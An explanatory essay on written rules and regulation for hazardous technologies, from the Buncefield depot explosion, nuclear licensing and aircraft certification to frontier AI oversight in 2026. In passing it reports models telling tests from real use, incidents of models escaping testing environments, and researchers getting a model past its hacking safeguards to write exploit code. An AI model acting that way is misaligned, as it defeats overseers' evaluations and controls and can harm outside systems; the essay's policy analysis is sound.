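# Company Policies and Legal Regulation as Safeguards for Hazardous Technology, from Aviation, Nuclear Power and Chemicals to Frontier AI

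## What written rules are and how they are layered

A hazardous technology is one whose failure can seriously harm many people, including people who never chose to use it. Examples include airliners, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and offshore oil rigs. Companies and governments control these technologies partly through engineering and partly through written rules, which range from acts of parliament to the instruction sheet beside a control panel. These rules include external regulation, which a public authority sets and can enforce through inspections and penalties, and internal policy, which a company writes and can change itself. A similar mix is now forming around the most capable AI systems, as their developers publish safety policies and a few legislatures begin to make parts of those policies compulsory.

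Safety researchers treat equipment, the people who run it, their organisations and their rules as a single sociotechnical system, because many accidents start in the connections between these parts. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe safety as an emergent property of the whole system. Testing components one at a time cannot establish safety, since an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. The paper also counts a deployed AI system as sociotechnical, and its definition includes the trained model, the developer's review and approval procedures, and the incentives of the developer's staff.

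An accident at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, illustrates this. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the regulators, the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authority, describes what happened. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank was filling with petrol from a pipeline. At 3.05 a.m. its gauge stuck at a constant reading, so none of the gauge's three alarms sounded. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the valves. That switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractor who installed it had apparently taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. The vapour exploded just after 6 a.m., injuring over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. The switch failed because the manufacturer had never made the padlock's purpose clear to the installer or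 the site, not because any part had worn out or broken.

### Rasmussen's layers

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) provides the usual model of who controls what in such a system. The research behind it began with control systems for hazardous plants at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. After studying accident records, the researchers widened their focus from machinery to operators, then to managers, and then to lawmakers. The resulting model has six levels. Government is at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself, where the hazardous process runs.

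A government makes laws that rank safety against other goals, such as employment. Regulators and associations interpret those laws in rules for particular kinds of workplace. The company adapts the rules to its own equipment in a company policy, managers turn the policy into plans, and staff operate the process. People at each level have to add detail because those above them do not know the local conditions.

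Information passes up through a different set of documents. Staff watch the process and keep logs and work reports for management. Operations reviews go from management to the company, and incident reports go to the regulator. Safety reviews and accident analyses reach the government, along with public opinion. Rasmussen regarded the whole system as a control task, like holding a boiler at a safe pressure. He wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel," because a controller has to know the state of the thing it controls.

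At Buncefield, rules came down to the control room from several levels, but very little information about a failing gauge went back up. The gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and the explosion. Supervisors sometimes logged the fault and sometimes just freed the gauge, and the operations manager did not know how often it was sticking. The company that legally operated the site had a board but no employees. Its directors met twice a year and relied on the terminal manager for safety news.

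The levels also change at different speeds. Rasmussen observed that technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law. He cited an estimate that American regulators need six to ten years to develop an adequate detailed rule. He also argued that ordinary cost pressure gradually pushes organisations towards the edge of safe operation, which is a concern for anyone who relies on written rules.

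An investigator can use the map to decide where to look, but not to predict which level will fail. Rasmussen insisted that each type of hazard needs its own analysis, because the controls that suit a reactor may not suit a ferry. The same caution applies to carrying lessons from oil storage to software, which researchers have nonetheless tried to do. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a related theory in which accidents come from inadequate control and feedback, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies it to the oversight of algorithms. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) uses Rasmussen's levels to examine the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide to managing AI risk, and asks whether work that staff do under the guide ever reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

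### Six kinds of written rule

The word "rule" covers documents with very different force. They differ in who writes them, who checks them, and what happens when someone breaches them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Prosecution, fines, sometimes prison |
| Regulation | A minister or agency, under powers from a statute | The regulator's inspectors | Enforcement orders, fines, prosecution |
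| Licence condition | The authority that grants the licence, for one named holder | The same authority | Penalties, or loss of the licence, which stops the activity |
| Technical standard | An industry, professional or national standards body | Certifiers, insurers and customers | Loss of a certificate or contract; legal penalties only where a law adopts the standard |
| Company policy | The company's board or head office | Internal or hired auditors, if anyone | Discipline, a change of policy, or nothing |
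| Working procedure | Site managers and engineers | Supervisors | Correction, retraining or discipline |

The Buncefield fuel depot had nearly every layer of written rules. The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 placed a general duty on employers, and the COMAH Regulations of 1999 required the operator to produce a safety report. A planning consent, the nearest thing there to a licence condition, limited the depot to 194,000 tonnes of fuel. British Standards gave guidance on building concrete walls that would hold a spill. Total, the oil company that ran the site from day to day, had supplied a Loss Control Manual from its head office. The lowest layer, the written procedures for filling a tank, had little detail. They gave no guidance on which tank to choose, or on whether anyone might deliberately fill past the high alarm. The eight supervisors each used the alarms in their own way.

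The COMAH Competent Authority judged that the explosion might well not have happened if the site had put the Loss Control Manual into practice. So the company already had a written rule that was probably good enough. Auditors had checked whether systems existed, but not whether anyone used them.

The courts could punish only breaches of law. Departing from a company manual is not a crime in itself, and it can matter in court only as evidence that the company broke a legal rule. Total paid £2 million in fines under the 1974 Act and another £600,000 for polluting water. The operating company, Hertfordshire Oil Storage, paid £1 million under the 1999 regulations and £450,000 for pollution, while the contractor who had left off the padlock paid £1,000. Including costs, five companies paid almost £10 million, according to *Buncefield response* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's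 workplace safety regulator.

The categories overlap most for technical standards. A standard is advice until a law or a contract makes it binding, and the body that writes it decides its scope. In 2009 an overfilled tank exploded at a Caribbean Petroleum terminal near San Juan, Puerto Rico. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates such accidents and makes recommendations, examined the American Petroleum Institute's standard on overfilling. The CSB's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 7* (2025) explains that the 2012 edition required an automatic prevention system only at remotely operated sites. The Board also concluded, in *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 2* (2025), that federal environmental rules gave the public no robust protection against this kind of explosion. In Britain, after the Buncefield explosion, industry, trade unions and the regulator jointly produced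 the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which fits none of the six rows neatly.

### Means or ends, narrow or broad

The most useful scheme for classifying rules by what they demand comes from the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), written by a committee of the US National Academies. The committee used "regulation" for any legally binding command, whether it comes from a statute, an agency or a court. A rule can require a means (an action to take) or an end (a result to achieve or avoid). It can also be narrow ("micro"), aimed at one contributor to the problem, or broad ("macro"), aimed at the problem as a whole. These two distinctions give four types of rule, and a petrol tank can illustrate all of them.

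A *micro-means* rule requires a specific action against a specific cause, such as fitting every petrol tank with an independent high-level switch and inspecting it every six months. Companies know exactly what to do, and inspectors can easily check whether they have done it. But Tank 912 at Buncefield had such a switch, installed new in July 2004. To prevent the accident, the rule would have had to require the padlock, and its author would have had to know something the installers did not.

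A *micro-ends* rule sets a result for one part of the system and leaves the method open. Here it might require overfill protection to fail no more than once in every hundred times it is needed. British practice moved in this direction after 2005. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* reports that a joint task group of industry and regulators advised sites to decide first how reliable the protection must be. LOPA multiplies the rate at which earlier safeguards fail by the probability that the next one also fails. If the gauge and the supervisors together let a tank pass its safe level once in ten years, and the switch fails on one demand in a hundred, the expected rate of overflow is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in a thousand years.

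The calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently. At Buncefield, one contractor looked after both the gauge and the switch, and the site relied more on each because the other was unreliable. With the switch already disabled, the frequency in the example rises from once in a thousand years to once in ten. Kroll and colleagues warn more generally that multiplying small probabilities supplied by manufacturers produces a false sense of control. Compliance is also harder to check than with a micro-means rule. An inspector cannot tell from looking at a switch that its failure rate is one in a hundred, and at Buncefield the routine test itself created the risk that staff would leave the lever in the wrong position.

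*Macro-means* rules require a company to manage the whole danger systematically by studying how its site could have a major accident, then writing down its controls, following them and revising them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this type its common name. Such rules are attractive because the worst risks often depend on the particular site. Throughput at the Buncefield terminal had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and people elsewhere controlled two of its three pipelines and could raise the flow without telling the supervisors. A national rule-writer would hardly have guessed either fact. The COMAH requirement for a safety report was a rule of this type. Hertfordshire Oil Storage produced a report, but a contractor wrote it and the board never scrutinised it. The report required a formal review whenever the site replaced critical equipment, but nobody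 carried one out when the new switch was installed.

The fourth type, *macro-ends*, forbids the disaster itself. Hertfordshire Oil Storage was convicted of breaking such a rule, a duty to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. This kind of duty still applies when the equipment changes or an accident has an unforeseen cause, but it is enforced mainly after the accident. The Transportation Research Board's committee said the threat of punishment may not be enough, because managers may believe that an accident will never happen and bankruptcy limits what a company can pay. The committee thought that relying only on penalties after the event could be unacceptable where the harm would be catastrophic.

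Everyday labels blur these differences. People usually call micro-means rules "prescriptive", often as a complaint, and micro-ends rules "performance-based", often as praise. Yet American pipeline and offshore regulators also apply "performance-based" to their macro-means rules, which require a management programme but set no safety result, so a company can comply fully and still have an accident. Many of the committee's members began the study thinking that those rules demanded particular outcomes. The committee found that regulators commonly combine the types, and it warned that there was a lack of systematic evidence on which works best and under what conditions.

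### Frontier AI as a hazardous technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and producing images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international assessment guided by more than 100 experts, report that several companies added safeguards to new models at release in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework that year, a document describing how a company plans to manage severe risks as its models improve. Governments had already declared at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England that particular safety risks arise at the frontier, naming misuse, control and cybersecurity, and a few jurisdictions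 are now turning some company practices into legal requirements. Kroll and colleagues object to describing AI as a disaster in itself because they think it draws attention away from the organisations that build and use it, but they still want the AI industry to adopt the methods of other high-risk industries.

The four types of rule also apply to a model that could help someone make a weapon. A micro-means rule would require developers to install a filter that blocks questions about cultivating listed pathogens. A micro-ends rule would require a model to pass a test before release, perhaps one showing that novices who use it plan a dangerous experiment no better than novices with a search engine. A macro-means rule would require each developer to study how its model could assist an attack, write a plan and follow it. A macro-ends rule would hold the developer responsible for any attack that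 its model materially assisted, or would state a broad duty. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the example of a duty that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that both narrow types suit AI badly. A fixed rule, their "guardrail", requires a regulator to know in advance which actions or results to demand, and AI is too varied and changes too quickly for that. They prefer macro-means rules, their "leash". Coglianese also sat on the committee behind the fourfold scheme, so the two works are not independent. A fixed test for help with weapons looks more feasible than their argument suggests, because the target is narrower than AI harm in general, but only if the test measures what the model will do in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment, which makes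 that condition harder to meet and means that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Most rules for frontier AI are currently company policies, and it is not settled who checks them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies. Seven received zero for internal auditing of AI risk, and the median score for risk governance as a whole was 20%. The scores rate published frameworks, so a company may do more checking in private than it has put in writing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

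### Who should write the rules, and who should enforce them?

Nearly everyone in these debates wants some rules, but they disagree about who should write them and who should punish violations. Licensing, a legal requirement to obtain official approval before building, operating or releasing something, gives the state the final decision. Self-regulation leaves both writing and enforcement to companies or their industry body. Under management-based regulation, a company writes its own controls and the law requires it to follow them. Some critics doubt that written rules of any kind do much to control a hazard when daily pressures work against them.

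Much of the dispute is about knowledge and motive. The people who best understand a process usually work for the company that profits from it, and a regulator without that interest may not know that a padlock matters. Both sides can cite Buncefield. Total's head office wrote a manual that could well have prevented the explosion, but the site did not follow it. Broad legal duties applied throughout, and the state used them to convict the companies more than four years after the depot burned.

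## The case for state approval before use

Supporters of state approval want a public authority to decide whether a hazardous technology may be used before it is put into use, rather than leave it to a court after an accident. A company would have to show officials that its plant, aircraft or AI model meets a binding public standard, and could not use it until they agreed.

Requiring state approval before use puts the burden of proof on the applicant. When nobody yet knows whether a design is safe, licensing makes the company wait, whereas a general legal duty lets it go ahead and leaves the authorities to prove a breach later. Supporters add that people who live beside a reactor never negotiated terms with its owner, and that a company that spends heavily on safety can lose business to a rival that does not. A standard that binds both companies removes that incentive to spend less on safety.

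### Why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough

One alternative is liability, the legal duty to compensate people after harming them. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a financial reason to prevent that harm, without any official telling it how. But Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, found in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that this incentive fails when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns.

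Suppose a plant has a 1% chance of an accident that would do 1,000 million in harm, and a safety system costing 5 million would remove the danger. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000 million = 10 million, so the system is worth buying. But a company with 200 million in assets can pay at most 200 million, whatever a court orders, so its expected liability is only 0.01 × 200 million = 2 million. If it considers only its own costs, it will not buy the system.

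In general, society gains from removing a risk whenever the cost is below *pH*, the probability of the accident times the harm. The company gains only when the cost is below *pA*, where *A* is the value of its assets. The company in the example would therefore refuse every such precaution costing between 2 million and 10 million. The safety system would pay for itself only if the company had at least 500 million in assets.

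Insurance does not automatically close the gap, because a company has little reason to buy cover for losses it would never have to pay. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, but insurers then have to price the risk. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) doubts that a market could price AI harms, which are hard to measure and have little history.

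Shavell's second reason for regulating in advance was that companies often escape being sued. Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to sue. In favour of liability, he argued that companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks, and that courts cost little when no accident happens. He concluded that societies should generally use liability and regulation together.

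His argument supports regulation in advance, but not licensing in particular. An inspector who finds a safety system missing can impose a modest fine the company can pay, and that may be enough. The case for full approval is strongest where a single failure would be intolerable and the inspector might arrive too late. The argument also fits some companies better than others. Total was one of the world's largest oil companies and could afford to pay, yet Buncefield still exploded. The leading AI developers are rich too, but an epidemic started with a model's help could cost more than any of them owns, and investigators might never trace it to the model.

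### How a nuclear licence works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial power reactor in the country. A 2025 executive order prompted a rewrite of many of its rules, but advocates of prior approval usually have in mind the system that took shape in the 1970s.

The applicant begins with a safety analysis report on the site and the design. Its core is a set of *design-basis accidents*, specified mishaps that the plant must withstand. One is the sudden break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water. The applicant must show by calculation that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), assuming that one piece of safety equipment fails at the same time. The Buncefield depot could not have passed under that rule, because the tank owner would have had to show that the petrol would stay in the tank with both the gauge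 stuck and the high-level switch out of action.

Reactor designers meet such demands through *defence in depth*, which means using several layers of protection so that no single failure releases radiation. Metal tubes hold the radioactive material, the reactor vessel and its pipes surround the tubes, and a thick containment building surrounds the vessel. Backup cooling protects these barriers, and there is an evacuation plan in case they fail.

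NRC staff question the applicant, often for years, and run some of their own calculations. A separate committee of specialists reviews the application, and local opponents can contest it at a hearing. Companies once had to get a permit to build the plant and then a licence to operate it. Since 1989 they have been able to apply for both at once.

The licence's most detailed conditions are the *technical specifications*, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs and how often staff must test it. If an emergency diesel generator breaks down, for example, many plants have 72 hours to repair it before they must begin shutting the reactor down. Staff can change the plant without asking the NRC only if they first check that the change does not raise the risk by more than a minimal amount.

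The NRC also stations *resident inspectors* at the plants. They have an office on site and can enter the control room unannounced. The agency reassigns them after a few years so they don't grow too close to the staff. Buncefield had no resident inspector who could have noticed the sticking gauge.

The weak point of licensing is that a licence shows only that a plant can survive the accidents somebody thought of. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse by misreading the situation. Before then, analysts had concentrated on large pipe breaks. The tsunami at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 was larger than the plant's designers had allowed for, and the NRC then ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready for events beyond those they had planned for.

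### How an aircraft gets its certificates

An airliner needs several approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The first is a *type certificate*, which covers the design. The FAA and the manufacturer start by setting the *certification basis*, the list of rules that the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the date of application, and they stay fixed for several years, so the manufacturer knows the requirements before spending most of the money. If the design has a new kind of feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes *special conditions* for it.

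The two sides then agree on a *means of compliance* for each rule, which is what will count as proof, such as a calculation, a laboratory test, an inspection or a flight. One rule for large airliners requires that everyone be able to leave within 90 seconds using half the exits. Airbus demonstrated this for its A380 in 2006, when 853 volunteers and 20 crew got out of a darkened aircraft in 78 seconds. Other rules concern events too rare to test. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's guidance puts at about one in a billion for each hour of flight, and the manufacturer must support that figure with analysis. The FAA lets the manufacturer's own engineers do much of the checking, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

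Next, the manufacturer needs a *production certificate* for its factory, because a well-designed aircraft can still be unsafe if workers assemble it badly. Each aircraft then receives its own airworthiness certificate. When a fault emerges in service, the FAA issues an *airworthiness directive*, a binding order to inspect or repair every affected aircraft. The FAA can forbid flights until the owner complies.

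The Boeing 787 went through most of these stages. Its lithium-ion batteries were new to large airliners, so the FAA wrote special conditions for them in 2007. Boeing estimated the chance of a battery giving off smoke at below one in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries gave off smoke on two aircraft in less than two weeks, when the fleet had flown under 100,000 hours. Boeing's estimate implied at most 0.01 such events by then. The FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States, other countries did the same, and flights resumed that spring after Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

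Critics can fairly say that the approval had rested on a bad number, but the later part of the system worked. The regulator already had the design on file, knew who owned the aircraft, and had clear legal power to ground them and an agreed procedure for letting them fly again.

### Proposals to license AI models

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote the main early statement of this position for AI, *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics, though they did not all endorse every claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to govern. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model after release, and a model can spread quickly once someone leaks, steals or copies it.

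They wanted governments to set up a process for writing safety standards, require developers to report what they are building, and enforce the standards. They thought companies' voluntary efforts were a useful first step but unlikely to be enough. For the most dangerous models, they considered requiring a deployment licence, which a developer would get by showing that it met the standards, much as a drug company must test a drug before selling it.

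They also considered a licence to *develop* a model. This goes further than most licensing, but they found precedents. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they can test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs must register and accept inspections. They argued that a thief can steal a model before its release, and that companies use new models internally long before the public does. In 2023 this was mostly foresight. By November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, which a check at release would have come too late to prevent.

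In the same paper, Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. They warned that hasty rules could lock in poor standards, that a regulator without enough experts could fall under the industry's influence, and that regulation tends to strengthen established companies. They emphasized developing standards and tests first because nobody could yet specify what a safe AI model must do, as aviation engineers can specify what a wing must withstand.

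In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (September 2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a federal agency, citing the NRC as one precedent. He favoured five members over a single head. The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, and write rules and impose penalties, both subject to court review. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein wanted it to be independent of the president, but thought recent Supreme Court decisions had probably made that impossible. He was undecided about licensing. The commission "might" have that power, he wrote, adding "This is not clear."

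California's November 2026 recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, are more specific about standards. The state's Government Operations Agency issued them with advice from four outside experts. The state, rather than the companies, would write baseline standards for all AI developers, who would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need a proven way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This would go well beyond SB 53, California's existing law on frontier models, which leaves companies to write their own safety frameworks. One of the four advisers, Gillian Hadfield, also co-wrote the 2023 paper, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

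The recommendations also include a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. A regulator would have trouble defining the term. Lorica asks whether it would cover a programming assistant that improves part of a training system, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear answer, he is unsure what a ban would prohibit. An aircraft regulator would settle such questions in the certification basis, before the manufacturer started work.

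None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California's scheme as described also does not include a formal licence. It is closer to the continuing oversight of certified aircraft, with outside testing and a power to ground the fleet, than to their initial approval.

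Some of the calls for state authority come from inside the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. These thresholds would exempt most smaller competitors and cover Anthropic, which counts against the suspicion that a leading company is inviting rules to hold back its rivals.

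### What the US government did in 2026

The federal government moved towards approval in a different way. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that an unsigned earlier draft allowed 90 days. Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

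Anthropic released two models a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of security partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

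The legal tool was a notice that Anthropic now needed an export licence. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, calls the notice's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Export rules cover the release of technology to foreigners, but the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside them. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy. According to the essay, that reading is strained because the same rules do not treat finished software as a release of technology just because someone might laboriously reconstruct its source code.

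It is also unclear how much danger the order averted. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including some from other companies, found the same flaws and could write the same demonstration. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic is an interested party, but it named the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison. The government published no threshold that others could use to check its judgment.

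The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported by the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions. These terms are similar to licence conditions, except that officials negotiated them with one company after shutting its product down.

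On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it first gave them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said this arrangement should not become "the long-term default". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the broad release to 9 July, a day after the administration reportedly approved it.

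Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain the framework. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

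*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models it covered, or whether a developer in the system could share its model with foreign governments. Adam Conner, who works for a left-leaning think tank, explained his reasoning at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will hardly treat the next request as optional. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as a disguised approval system.

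The label fairly describes the government's power, but the episode is a poor test of licensing because it lacked the parts that make nuclear and aircraft approval predictable. Airbus knew before its evacuation test that the limit was 90 seconds, whereas OpenAI had no published standard to meet and Anthropic learned of the objection to Fable 5 three days after release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of licensing for roughly that reason. Supporters of approval can use the episode to argue for a statute, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) does in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. In her view, the order set up the framework for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Opponents can answer that a government with the power to approve models will be tempted to use it in this unpredictable way whatever the statute provides.

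### Did licensing stifle nuclear power?

Opponents of licensing AI usually cite the history of American nuclear reactors. Utilities cancelled more than 100 of them, including every one they ordered between 1974 and the end of that decade. If regulation made this clean source of power too expensive to compete, it left the public breathing more coal smoke. NASA climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. Regulators always have a reason to demand more safety measures, because they are blamed for accidents at plants they approve but not for deaths that an unbuilt plant would have prevented.

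There is good evidence that changing rules raised costs. Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) found that the real cost of building a unit of nuclear capacity rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, and he attributed much of the rise to tighter safety requirements. The NRC often changed its requirements while plants were under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. In the extreme case, the Shoreham plant on Long Island, the county refused to take part in the detailed evacuation planning that the NRC began to require after Three Mile Island, and the owner abandoned the finished plant, which had cost over $5 billion.

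But growth in electricity demand also fell sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, leaving utilities with orders for plants they no longer needed, and high interest rates raised the cost of anything slow to build. Most of the collapse in orders came before Three Mile Island and the rules that followed it. Weak demand cannot explain why each plant cost more, and the best evidence points to several causes for that increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers made up over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

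Comparisons between countries are also evidence against blaming the approval requirement itself for rising nuclear construction costs. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose far less steeply in most of the other countries than in the United States, and they fell in South Korea. All seven countries required official approval, but South Korea built the same few designs repeatedly, while American utilities ordered many different ones.

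A later American project tested one proposed remedy, a combined licence that removed the need for a second full approval after construction. The owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia obtained one in 2012. The reactors still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. The main contractor went bankrupt during construction. Critics of the NRC reply that the licence made small changes on site slow to approve. They have a point, but those delays hardly account for such a large overrun.

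Regulation was probably one of several causes that made American reactors considerably more expensive. The added cost came largely from requirements that changed after companies had committed their money. Aircraft certification avoids much of this by fixing the rules at the start, and the industry has kept producing new airliners under it. An AI regulator could also fix the rules for each model, but only for a short period, because the abilities it needs to test for may change within months. Delay would also matter more than the approval fee, because a model held back for a year may be obsolete by the time it is released, whereas a reactor that opens a year late can still sell power for decades.

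## The case for rules written and policed by the industry

Supporters of self-regulation would leave the rules to the industry, whose engineers usually know best where a system is likely to fail. They also point out that a regulator's test for this year's AI models may not suit next year's, while a company can change its own rule at the next board meeting.

Companies can change their rules much faster than regulators can. Rasmussen cited an estimate that American regulators need six to ten years to produce an adequate detailed rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A company can weaken a rule just as quickly, so speed is an advantage only if somebody is watching the changes.

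Companies have also created controls before any law required them. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, cites Microsoft, whose internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once blocked the use of real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the European Union's AI Act was largely copied from procedures that companies had already built. But he accepts that nobody independent checks whether the companies follow them.

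If one company's accident damages the whole industry, its competitors have a reason to make it operate safely, and they are harder to fool than a government official. Something similar happened in June 2026, when OpenAI had to limit the release of its new models two weeks after the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. The American nuclear industry suffered much more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

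### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and the reactor shut down, all as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which meant only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had shut.

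Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument led the operators to believe the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby.

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. Their reactor was running at low power, and they closed a backup valve in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

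The accident at Three Mile Island hurt the whole industry. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for a time and imposed new requirements on every plant. The plant's Unit 1, which the accident had not damaged, stayed shut until 1985. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying the NRC.

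### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and he hired many others from the nuclear navy. The standard account of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the executives' view that any one of them could ruin all the others.

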